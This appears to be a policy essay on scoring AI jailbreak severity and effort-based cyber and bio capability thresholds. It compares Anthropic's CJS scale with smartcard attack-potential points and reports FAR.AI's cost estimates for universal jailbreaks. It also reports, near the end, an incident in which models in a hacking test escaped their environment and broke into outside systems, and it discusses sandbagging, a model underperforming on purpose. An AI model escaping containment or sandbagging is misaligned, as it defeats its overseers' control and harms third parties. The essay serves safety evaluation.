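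Adding points makes more sense here than it does for smartcards. If each point stands for a multiple, adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, and the harm from a jailbreak is plausibly the damage from one use times the number of uses times the number of people able to use it. If the damage from one use is zero, the product is zero, which fits the rule that scoring stops in that case. But adding also allows trade-offs that a government might not accept. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help with one vulnerability could get 4 points for capability gain and none for anything else. Another with only 1 point for capability gain could easily score higher by being broad, easy to use and public.

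Anthropic partly corrects for this by letting assessors use their judgement to raise the calculated level, but never to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, if the developer cannot fix it quickly, or if it becomes much more dangerous when combined with another known jailbreak.

The floor stops a company from lowering a high total afterwards. It protects less against a low initial score, because scoring capability gain also requires judgement. An assessor has to decide which tools count as widely available and whether their output is as good as the jailbroken model's. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon findings are right, the jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and the other three axes would not matter.

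### Comparison with smartcard scoring

Discoverability roughly corresponds to identification in smartcard scoring, which is the work of developing an attack for the first time. Ease of weaponization corresponds to exploitation, because the assessor assumes the attacker already has the "recipe" for the jailbreak, much as smartcard scoring assumes the second attacker has a script.

| | Smartcard attack potential | CJS scale |
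|---|---|---|
| Working out the attack | Identification | Discoverability |
| Using it once it is known | Exploitation | Ease of weaponization |
| More points mean | A harder attack | An easier attack |
| If the discoverer keeps it secret | Evaluators still assume that others get the script | Discoverability scores zero |

The last row shows an important difference. A leak does not change a smartcard's exploitation score. On the CJS scale, a jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports in confidence gets no points for discoverability, even if someone else could find it in an afternoon, but it gets full points if somebody then posts it online. Scoring this way is reasonable for deciding what to fix today, but it makes the score a poor measure of how strong the safeguards are.

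The CJS scale also has no units, so two assessors could agree that a jailbreak takes "a great deal of skilled prompting" and have quite different amounts of work in mind. Smartcard evaluators at least start from hours, euros and numbers of cards before converting them into points.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a flaw in a free software component that many companies used to record what their programs did. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021.

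Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to show how scores change with time. If somebody had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been high. If somebody did the same today, the capability gain would be zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The rating would drop to CJS-0, which Anthropic says is "because the baseline moved".

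The same principle helps determine what Fable 5's classifiers block. Anthropic wants them to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. It treats searches that other models can already do as low-risk, though the classifiers still block many of them as a precaution. As other models improve, more of Fable 5's work counts as low-risk, even if Fable 5 itself doesn't change. The Frontier Model Forum likewise expects that some advanced cyber capabilities "may become commonplace defensive practice in the future".

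Log4Shell is an easy case for a moving baseline because defences improved along with attackers' tools. Software makers issued patches, and server owners can use the same scanners as attackers to find vulnerable servers. Causing harm through Log4Shell is probably harder now than it was in December 2021. The argument for a moving baseline is much weaker when attackers' tools improve and defences stay the same.

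### Should the baseline move?

Suppose an attacker needs 24 months to cause a certain harm without a particular model and 6 months with it. Later, other tools improve and cut the time without the model to 3 months. Better agent software also cuts the time with the model to 3 months.

| | First assessment | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Effort without the model | 24 months | 3 months |
| Effort with the model | 6 months | 3 months |
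| Uplift against current tools | Fourfold | None |
| Uplift against the original 24 months | Fourfold | Eightfold |

The CJS scale measures capability gain against current tools, so a jailbreak of this model would now score zero, although an attacker who once needed two years needs only three months. Measured against the original baseline, the model has become twice as dangerous.

The case for the moving baseline is that it isolates what one model adds. At the first assessment, repairing the jailbreak would delay the attacker by 18 months. At the later one, it would cause no delay, because the attacker could switch to something else. A developer with ten jailbreaks to fix and staff for three should work on the ones whose repair would slow attackers down. With a fixed baseline from before December 2021, finding Log4Shell would still count as a severe ability, and a developer might block defenders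 from running a check that any scanner can do.

The argument for the fixed baseline is that it avoids the "slippery slope", in which several models together make a harm easy to cause, though no single model is responsible. For example, five companies might each release a model that cuts the remaining effort by a third. Each company compares its model with what was available the day before and accepts any uplift below twofold.

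| Model | Effort before release | Effort after release | Uplift from this model | Total uplift since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 16 months | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 16 months | 10.7 months | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Third | 10.7 months | 7.1 months | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 7.1 months | 4.7 months | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Fifth | 4.7 months | 3.2 months | 1.5 | 7.6 |

No model crosses the limit, even though an attacker now needs less than a seventh of the original time. If the baseline had stayed fixed at 24 months, the second model would have crossed the limit.

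The problem can arise even if no company's model improves on another's. Suppose three closed models can each cut an attacker's effort from 24 months to 3. If one company repairs its safeguards, attackers can use the other two models and still need only 3 months. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, even though the effort would return to 24 months if all three repaired their safeguards.

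The baseline should therefore include only tools that nobody can now take away. Scanners, published attack code and open-weight models will stay available whatever a developer does, so it makes sense to count them when deciding whether a repair is worthwhile. Other companies' closed models are different because their owners can repair them too. Leaving those models out would keep pressure on all three companies in the example. It would also have made the Amazon findings harder to dismiss, to the extent that Anthropic's comparison relied on closed models such as GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8. The comparison with Moussouris's "normal defenders" would still have counted against treating the findings as an emergency.

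Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline. Its capability threshold for novel biological weapons compares a model with the best AI models of 2023, while the CJS scale compares a jailbreak with current tools. The two baselines suit different decisions. A capability threshold determines whether a model needs strong safeguards, and that need shouldn't disappear because competitors have released equally dangerous models. The severity scale helps decide how urgently to fix a flaw in those safeguards. Because it measures a jailbreak against current tools, a low score isn't evidence that the harm is still difficult to cause.

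### The price of defeating safeguards

The nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models' safeguards in July 2026 and measured attacker effort in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking.

| Model | Estimated cost |
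|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested, or $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The highest figure is at least 240 times the lowest. All four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions, which is an advantage over comparing each company's account of its own safeguards.

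FAR.AI cautions that the estimates assume an attacker who has its toolkit. They measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with that toolkit and are not market prices. An attacker without it would have to build something similar, which could cost far more than $58. ENISA rates smartcard attacks by how difficult they are for outsiders, and under that rule the cost of building a toolkit would count.

Other omissions make the estimates too high. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks, and its main figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, adding expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Expert teams have also jailbroken stronger models quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a single-exchange jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within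 days. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI's tests, and it wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. Still, $14,000 is best read as the amount up to which one automated method was expected to fail, and an attacker could succeed with less.

In CJS terms, the dollar figure mostly reflects discoverability and, to some extent, breadth, but not capability gain. A $24 jailbreak of a model that hacks poorly may be less dangerous than a $14,000 jailbreak of one that hacks very well.

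FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, which makes the choice of baseline matter even more. Anthropic measures capability gain against a set of tools that includes weaker AI models. If assessors count what those models can do when jailbroken, one careless company lowers the severity scores of jailbreaks for every other company. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could score zero because Grok 4.5 can do the same task for $24 more. Attackers would gain nothing from the Fable 5 jailbreak, but the sensible response would be to fix Grok 4.5's safeguards first and then score the Fable 5 jailbreak again.

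### Rival scales and criticism

A few days before Anthropic outlined its four axes, CNAS proposed a different set for the US government to use. Two of them, universality and diffusion, resemble breadth and discoverability. A third, "unlocks", combines how dangerous the information is with whether people could already get it elsewhere. The fourth, "depth", is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. It has no direct counterpart on the CJS scale. Any cyber scale should include depth, because an attack like those in AISI's simulated networks takes dozens of steps, and a jailbreak that fails after the first answer would help an attacker with few of them.

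CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. The company whose model was jailbroken would then no longer choose the baseline. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, says developers currently listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, and so has better access than most researchers. In smartcard certification, a developer can also dispute a score, but the certifying body makes the final decision.

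Anthropic modelled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports a common language but argues that CVSS has often misled its users. A CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected computer. The newsletter cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. It also notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on these scores.

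A jailbreak score could mislead people in the same way. The same technique might make a customer-service chatbot say something foolish, or make an AI agent with access to a company's live systems do serious damage. The CJS scale does not separately score what the model is connected to. Organisations that use the model would have to adjust the score for this themselves, and Resilient Cyber doubts that most will, since few did so with CVSS.

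The newsletter's author also objects that AI companies would own the scale that rates failures in their own products, and would prefer to see it run by a group such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success, but the companies do have a conflict of interest. If Anthropic decides which tools are "widely available", it influences how serious jailbreaks of its own models appear.

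In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. An industry-wide proposal could keep each company from inventing a separate scale. But the forum's members are AI developers, so outsiders would still need a way to challenge a score.

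## Drafting and re-scoring an effort-based threshold for an AI model

No published proposal appears to apply the Common Criteria's attack-potential points to AI capability thresholds. The closest is probably *Graph of Effort* (2025), a method for judging how easily attackers could use AI to exploit a publicly listed software flaw. For each stage of an attack, an analyst asks whether a ready-made AI tool or model exists and, if not, whether the attacker could find the data to train one. The method measures how hard it is to bring AI into an attack, but a developer needs to know how hard the attack still is for someone who has a particular model.

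The threshold below is an illustration with invented scores and prices. It uses the smartcard points, which nobody has checked against attacks that use AI.

### Writing the threshold

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Harm | An attacker takes control of the control-room network of a regional electricity company |
| Success rate | At least 10 percent for one live attempt |
| Effort | Time, expertise, equipment and access, scored in two phases with the smartcard points |
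| Date and tools | The public tools, prices and security updates of the assessment date, listed by version |
| Cut-off | The model crosses the threshold if the easiest attack scores below 21 |
| Re-scoring | Every six months, and after any of three listed events |

Testers can build a copy of such a network and try the whole attack on it, which they could not do with a harm such as "severe disruption". Because there may be several ways to break in, the draft counts only the easiest attack testers find. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* similarly treats a model as posing a risk if it meets any one of several sets of requirements.

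Irregular also suggests fixing a success rate in advance, such as 10 percent, plotting success against difficulty, and finding the difficulty at which success falls to that rate. The draft keeps the 10 percent rate but holds the task fixed, so testers look for the least effort an attacker needs to reach that rate.

The rate applies to a single live attempt because many targets react to failed attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a login page that locks accounts after several wrong passwords with a program on the attacker's own computer, which they can try to break as often as they like. A control room is more like the login page. The attacker may still rehearse on a copy of the network, and that rehearsal counts as effort under the draft.

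Rehearsal is part of the identification phase, in which the first attacker builds agent software around the model, tunes it on the copy and shows that the attack works. In the exploitation phase, a second attacker uses the finished software and written instructions to attack another electricity company. Wei and colleagues divide computing in nearly the same way, into what is used to improve an agent beforehand and what is used to run it during an attack.

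Two of the smartcard factors need changes:

- **Equipment** covers what the attacker spends on computing and bought software in each phase. ENISA's limits of €10,000 and €200,000 apply to the purchase price of an instrument, but people who use AI models mostly rent computing.
- **Access** covers how tightly a company guards anything else the attack needs. It uses the points for open samples, which are 0 for something public, 2 for something shared under a non-disclosure agreement, and 5 or 9 for better-guarded items.

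The draft leaves out the number of samples, because using a model doesn't destroy it, and assumes that the attacker has no confidential knowledge of the target. It also follows ENISA's rule against counting the same work twice. Evaluators may score special software written during identification either as equipment or as time and expertise, and the draft scores it as time and expertise.

Most companies define their thresholds around one kind of attacker. Amazon's cyber threshold, quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), concerns a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. A points-based threshold covers a wider range of attackers, since an expert who works for a few days and a less skilled person who works for weeks can get similar scores, but it is harder to picture.

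The cut-off of 21 is the lowest score that counts as resisting attackers with enhanced-basic attack potential, so a model crosses the threshold once such attackers can succeed. There is no AI-specific reason to choose 21, but a developer could check it by scoring real attacks, much as the smartcard experts use well-known attacks as reference points.

Jackson and colleagues describe one candidate case from early 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. On the draft's table, the attack scores about 10 to 14: 3 points for taking under a month to work out, 4 for taking under a week to repeat, 3 for ordinary equipment and between 0 and 4 for expertise. The AI agent scanned thousands of systems for a way in, so these break-ins were probably much easier than an attack on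 one well-defended electricity company. Still, criminals do carry out attacks with scores this low, so a developer that set its cut-off at 10 would act too late.

The draft threshold is absolute, so the attack also has to score above 21 without the model. Otherwise every model would cross the threshold. If a team of several specialists working without AI needs over a month to prepare the attack, over a month to repeat it, and specialized equipment both times, the attack scores 33.

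### The same model scored twice

At release, an expert needs six weeks to build agent software that keeps the model on task through a long attack. The trial runs cost €40,000 in computing. The expert also relies on a software kit that the developer shares only with business customers under a non-disclosure agreement. A proficient attacker can then repeat the attack in five days for €12,000.

Eight months later, a group of programmers publishes much better agent software for free. The model's weights have not changed, but a proficient attacker can now adapt the software to the target in three days for €6,000, and a layman can repeat the attack in an afternoon for €900.

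| Factor | At release | After the software is published |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month, then under a week: 5 + 4 | Under a week, then under a day: 2 + 3 |
| Expertise | Expert, then proficient: 5 + 2 | Proficient, then layman: 2 + 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized both times: 3 + 4 | Standard both times: 1 + 2 |
| Access | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Total | 25 | 10 |

The attack's score has fallen from moderate to no rating, and the model has crossed the "below 21" threshold. The programmers may have spent a year on their software, but that year no longer counts once anyone can download it. ENISA has the same rule for mature attacks, except that a certifying body picks the date from which it applies, while for published software that is clearly the publication date.

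Expertise accounts for 5 of the 15 lost points, time and equipment for 4 each, and access for 2. If the price of computing had fallen and nothing else had changed, the total would have been exactly 21 and the model would have stayed on the safe side of the threshold. A developer that tracked only the cost of an attack would therefore have missed that the model crossed it.

A total can also hide important differences between attacks. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reports that Schröder and Breier, who studied attacks on machine-learning models in self-driving cars, concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort. AI is the target in their study, but thresholds for AI models have the same problem. Two attacks could both score 20, one because it takes rare skill and the other because it takes a lot of money, and a company would guard against them differently. Developers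 should publish the separate scores along with the total.

People in the car industry have complained about its version of attack potential, which is another reason to be careful with borrowed tables. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Greiner and colleagues found that this version gives inconsistent results that often do not match reality, partly because analysts interpret one factor, the attacker's "window of opportunity", in very different ways. Analysts could also interpret "expert" differently for AI, since it might mean an expert in hacking or in building agent software. In the draft, it refers to whichever of these skills the attack requires at a higher level.

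### How large a margin would have been enough?

At release, the score was four points above the cut-off. The developer could have tested this margin by lowering each factor by one category in both phases.

| What gets one category easier | Points lost | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 2 | 23 |
| Time | 3 | 22 |
| Equipment | 4 | 21 |
| Expertise | 5 | 20 |
| All four | 14 | 11 |

A one-step change in expertise alone would have crossed the threshold. That calculation takes five minutes and doesn't require forecasting which tool will appear, so there is little reason to omit it.

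The last row comes close to what happened in the example, but it makes a poor general rule. To stay at 21 after losing 14 points, a model would need a score of 35 at release. The attack scores less than that with no model at all, so every model would fail, even one that is useless to attackers.

Experiments can narrow the range. Wei and colleagues gave an open-weight model a small computing budget, equal to running one high-end graphics processor for eight hours, and looked at how far an attacker could improve its hacking with no outside help. They tried five methods:

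- making repeated attempts
- allowing more steps per attempt
- having the model rewrite its own prompts after failures
- training the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the agent software's workflow

On one set of exercises, drawn from a competition for high-school students, performance rose by more than 40 percent relative to the starting point. The model was far weaker than today's and the exercises were easy, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. The procedure is still worth copying. Before release, a developer could give its model a fixed budget for improving the agent software around it, then score the attack with the improved version. In the example, this might have shown how much of the expert's six weeks of work the model could do by itself.

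Such a test still leaves out ideas that other people will have later. To estimate their effect, a developer could re-score its older models with current tools and record how far each score fell. Suppose that nine out of ten models lost no more than 8 points in six months. With an 8-point margin, a model would need a score of 29 to be released without safeguards, so the model in the example, at 25, would have had them from the start.

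Nobody has published a record of this kind. Eli and Joel, two risk-assessment researchers working with SaferAI, made an early attempt to forecast how much a model gains over time from improvements made after training. They found the data insufficient and called for experiments, especially on how well improvements combine and on tests of dangerous abilities. Until somebody collects such data, any margin is partly guesswork, and a developer should lean towards a large one when safeguards are cheap.

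### What should force a new score?

| Event | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Re-score every six months |
| Public tool release | Re-score if new public software halves the cost of success, or raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, on a short set of test tasks |
| Price fall | Recalculate when computing for the attack has become cheap enough to change its equipment category |
| Incident | Re-score if anyone, or any model acting by itself, does something that the last score implied was harder |

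ENISA revises its equipment tables because computing power grows, tools become cheaper and easier to get, and new tools appear. The Frontier Model Forum also wants companies to update their descriptions of cyber threats regularly, as new kinds of attack appear and the balance between attackers and defenders shifts.

The fixed interval is the easiest of the four rules to enforce because nobody has to notice a change, but it is also the slowest. In the example, testers would have scored the model at month six and again at month twelve, four months after the new software appeared in month eight. The rule on public tools would remove most of that delay. It needs a short set of tasks that testers can run within a day or two, because hundreds of new agent tools appear and fully evaluating each one would be impractical.

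If the testers recorded how much computing each run used, they can re-score the attack after a price fall without new testing. The €12,000 cost of repeating the attack has to fall by only a sixth for its score to drop by 2 points, while the €40,000 cost of working the attack out has to fall fourfold. A fourfold fall would take about six and a half months at the thirteenfold yearly rate that Roodman and Bye found, though that rate is too fast for a single unchanged model.

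Incidents can reveal abilities that testers missed. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's preliminary account, as CSIS summarises it, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained higher privileges and moved from system to system. No human attacker directed them, so there was no attacker effort to score. But the incident was strong evidence that a person seeking the same result might need little skill, and any existing score based on a higher skill requirement would have needed checking at once.

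A full evaluation takes weeks, so the draft gives the developer 14 days after an event to produce a new score. A developer that misses this deadline must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Scores can also rise, for example when electricity companies fix the flaws an attack relies on. The developer should then be able to relax its safeguards, but only after a complete new evaluation, not on the basis of a calculation.

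### Helpful-only models as open samples

A helpful-only model resembles the open samples that smartcard developers give to laboratories. Both have some protections removed and save testers time, and real attackers might or might not be able to get one.

The two scores above include no points for the difficulty of getting a helpful-only version. They are used to decide whether the model needs safeguards, so they measure it without any. If a developer could add 9 points for guarding the helpful-only version well, it might conclude that the model needs no safeguards only because it already has them.

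The open-sample rule is useful for the next decision, which is whether the safeguarded product is hard enough to misuse. As with a smartcard, the evaluator works out two scores and takes the lower one. Here is the example model after the agent software came out, with safeguards added:

| Factor | Getting past the safeguards | Stealing the helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 + 4 | 2 + 3 |
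| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 2 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 2 | 1 + 2 |
| Getting the helpful-only version | Not needed: 0 | Critical: 9 |
| Total | 21 | 19 |

The result is 19, still below the cut-off. Better refusals would raise only the first column, so even perfect refusals would leave the score at 19. The developer therefore has to guard the helpful-only version as carefully as it trains the public one. The table gives at most nine points for an open sample, whether the thief would have to bribe one employee or defeat the security of an entire data centre, so an AI version would need finer categories at the top.

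The smartcard rule lets evaluators ignore the score calculated with the sample if the attack is impractical without it, but this exception should not carry over to AI models. It makes sense for smartcards because an attacker with a sample still has to break an ordinary card, with all its protections. Someone who steals a helpful-only model can cause the harm without using the public model, so evaluators have to count the theft even if nobody can get past the public model's safeguards.

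The likelihood of theft depends on who attempts it. RAND, a US research institute, considered how to protect model weights from a range of attackers and concluded that adequate security may require investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". If someone steals the weights and posts them online, or the developer publishes them, anyone can train the refusals away. The safeguards then add nothing, so the 9 points become 0 and the score drops to 10.

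By the same logic, fine-tuning adds no points if customers can do it through the developer's own service, because that access is public. If only evaluators can do it, it counts as an open sample. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data one level deeper than access to a helpful-only model, which it groups with methods that involve only sending requests and reading the answers.

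A helpful-only model may still perform below its ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two reasons. A general reluctance to do harm will probably disappear if the developer includes some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training. "Sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly to appear safe, could survive that training if the model does it only on the few tasks that matter most. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself is a better remedy, provided the model would also sandbag on the training tasks. Redwood judged models at the time incapable of such targeted deception, but they were much weaker than current ones. A score from prompting alone should therefore carry a larger margin.

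ENISA tells laboratories to request open samples only when they have a particular attack in mind, and says developers should decline routine requests. That would be a bad rule for AI, because testers are often looking for abilities that nobody has thought of. Some restraint is still justified. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and that a leak of the evaluators' fine-tuning data could help others. Temporary accounts and testing on the developer's premises would reduce both risks while still giving evaluators the access they need.

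### AI replaces the skill that the points measure

An attack scores more points if it takes more skill and time, and AI models supply both. Jackson and colleagues write that an attacker's sophistication and an attack's complexity are no longer linked. In a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group.

This would be a serious problem for a smartcard evaluator, because a rating based on the scarcity of experts is less useful when anyone can rent one. A developer using a capability threshold, however, wants to find out whether this is happening. The score covers only what a person still has to contribute, so it should fall if the model contributes more.

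However, the points don't distinguish between attacks with low computing costs. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of about 15 hours. If a layman could set up and repeat such an attack, each time within a day, it would score 7. It would also score 7 if the computing cost $9,000, because everything up to €10,000 counts as standard equipment. Both attacks score far below the cut-off of 21, so the difference in cost doesn't matter for this threshold. A company that wanted a second, stricter threshold would need price bands at perhaps €100 and €1,000.

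Scale is harder to account for. A state-sponsored group already has experts, so AI may mainly let it attack more targets at once, which the score for a single attack doesn't measure. The drop in exploitation points from 10 to 5 in the example is a partial warning, because it means that repeating the attack has become much easier. To estimate total damage, a developer would still need to know how many attackers there are.

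### Nobody can recall published weights

If a closed model crosses the threshold, its developer can add safeguards the same day. Re-scoring an open-weight model may seem pointless, because its developer can do nothing about the copies people already have.

Re-scoring has some use even after a model is published. Electricity companies can strengthen their defences if they learn that an attack has become easy, and the developer can consider the result before publishing its next model. Owners of flawed security chips similarly could not repair them but benefited from knowing about the flaw.

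This reply is weak because it does nothing to prevent the harm. A better answer is to make the decision earlier. Redwood Research's case for periodic re-testing holds only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. Eli and Joel likewise argue that assessments of the risk from publishing weights, or from their theft, should allow for improvements that other people will make later.

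Suppose a score typically falls 3 points every six months. A closed model that the developer re-scores twice a year needs a margin of 3 points, plus some allowance for surprises. If attackers will use published weights for two years, the margin is 12 points, and the model needs a score of 33 at release. The attack already scores 33 without any model, so the rule would block publication of every model that helps with this attack at all.

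Few open-weight developers would accept that, and a straight-line forecast is crude. It is more practical to offer the model through a closed service first, let outsiders build tools for it, and publish the weights only if the score is still high after six months or a year. The developer loses some users by waiting, but can replace part of the forecast with a measurement.

### A few testers against everyone else's later work

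A developer may have twenty people test a model for a month, but after release, thousands of programmers spend years finding better ways to use it. It seems unreasonable to expect the testers to find what those programmers will.

Redwood Research accepts this and narrows the claim that a test has to support. A red team stands in for particular attackers, so it needs to be at least as capable as they are. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model. But no team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community".

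A red team doesn't need to predict better ways to use a model, provided the researchers who find them publish their work. The red team can download a new method as easily as terrorists can, so it stays ahead of them if it tests again. When a developer re-scores a model under the draft threshold, it is in effect dividing time into short periods in which little changes and running a new test for each.

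This argument works well for lone attackers and small groups, who depend mostly on public tools. It is weaker for states and large criminal organisations, which can develop better software and keep it secret. A red team might not match them even on the day of the test. The draft threshold mainly concerns attackers with no more than enhanced-basic attack potential, so the argument probably covers most of them. A threshold for state programmes would need testers with far more money, or a much larger margin.

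The argument also depends on the developer re-testing faster than attackers adopt a new tool. Criminals can use agent software the day it is published, so a 14-day limit for re-testing could give them up to two weeks' lead. During that time, the only protection is a margin set beforehand or safeguards already in place.

### Harms that nobody can test from start to finish

Testers can attack a copy of an electricity company's systems, but they can't make and release a dangerous virus to find out how long it takes. A biological threshold therefore has to rely on tests of separate steps with harmless substitutes, and on estimates for whatever those tests can't cover.

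Smartcard evaluators also rely on estimates. For instance, they may recover part of a key and calculate how long the rest would take, which works because the remaining work is much like the work they have already done. Evaluators can't make a similar calculation from a test of a plan for growing a virus, because writing the plan isn't much like growing the virus.

In a hypothetical case, an attack takes a novice 32 weeks without a model: 4 for planning, 8 for obtaining materials and 20 for laboratory work. Testers find that the model cuts planning to 1 week. If it helps with nothing else, the total is 29 weeks. If it also halves the laboratory work, the total is 19. If the threshold is 24 weeks, the fourfold gain in planning isn't enough to show whether the model has crossed it.

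The best response is to report a range and act on its lower end, here 19 weeks, until a laboratory trial with harmless organisms narrows it. This puts the burden of the uncertainty on the developer, which is also the party able to pay for the trial. A biological threshold is probably better stated in weeks, with the untested steps listed separately, because points on the smartcard scale would suggest more precision than anyone has.

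### Developers who score their own models

An outside laboratory scores a smartcard, whereas AI developers often score their own models. A developer avoids the cost of safeguards if its model scores high.

Outside evaluators test some models, but usually in a hurry. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and evaluating a new smartcard chip takes about three person-months. In a week, evaluators can try existing tests and simple prompts, but they generally can't build agent software for the model or repeat tests that went wrong, which the identification score depends on. Hurried evaluators tend to overestimate the effort an attack takes, so a week of outside testing could make a model look safer than it is.

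Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | Some access to the model's internals, and fine-tuning | Substantial |
| AL3 | Full access to the internals | Comprehensive |

They suggest AL2 for releases with a large jump in ability. The draft threshold would need at least AL2, because evaluators at AL1 could not fine-tune the model and might know little about the agent software the developer uses internally.

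A developer could also run the tests itself and let outsiders check the scoring. They would need the records of each attempt, the money spent, the hours of human help and the reasons for each category. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers publicly reported about elicitation with the Code's requirements, and credits Anthropic, for instance, with flexible token limits in its hacking tests. Checking records is much cheaper than repeating the tests, and outsiders could catch a careless "expert" rating that way. They would not learn of an easier attack that the developer's testers never tried, so somebody outside the company still has to look for one.

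To re-score a model, evaluators need the exact version they scored before. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outsiders keep access to a model after newer ones replace it, so that they can repeat earlier tests. Once a developer retires a closed model, attackers can no longer use it, so the developer can reasonably stop re-scoring it. If the weights are public or stolen, attackers will still have the old version, so evaluators should keep a copy too.
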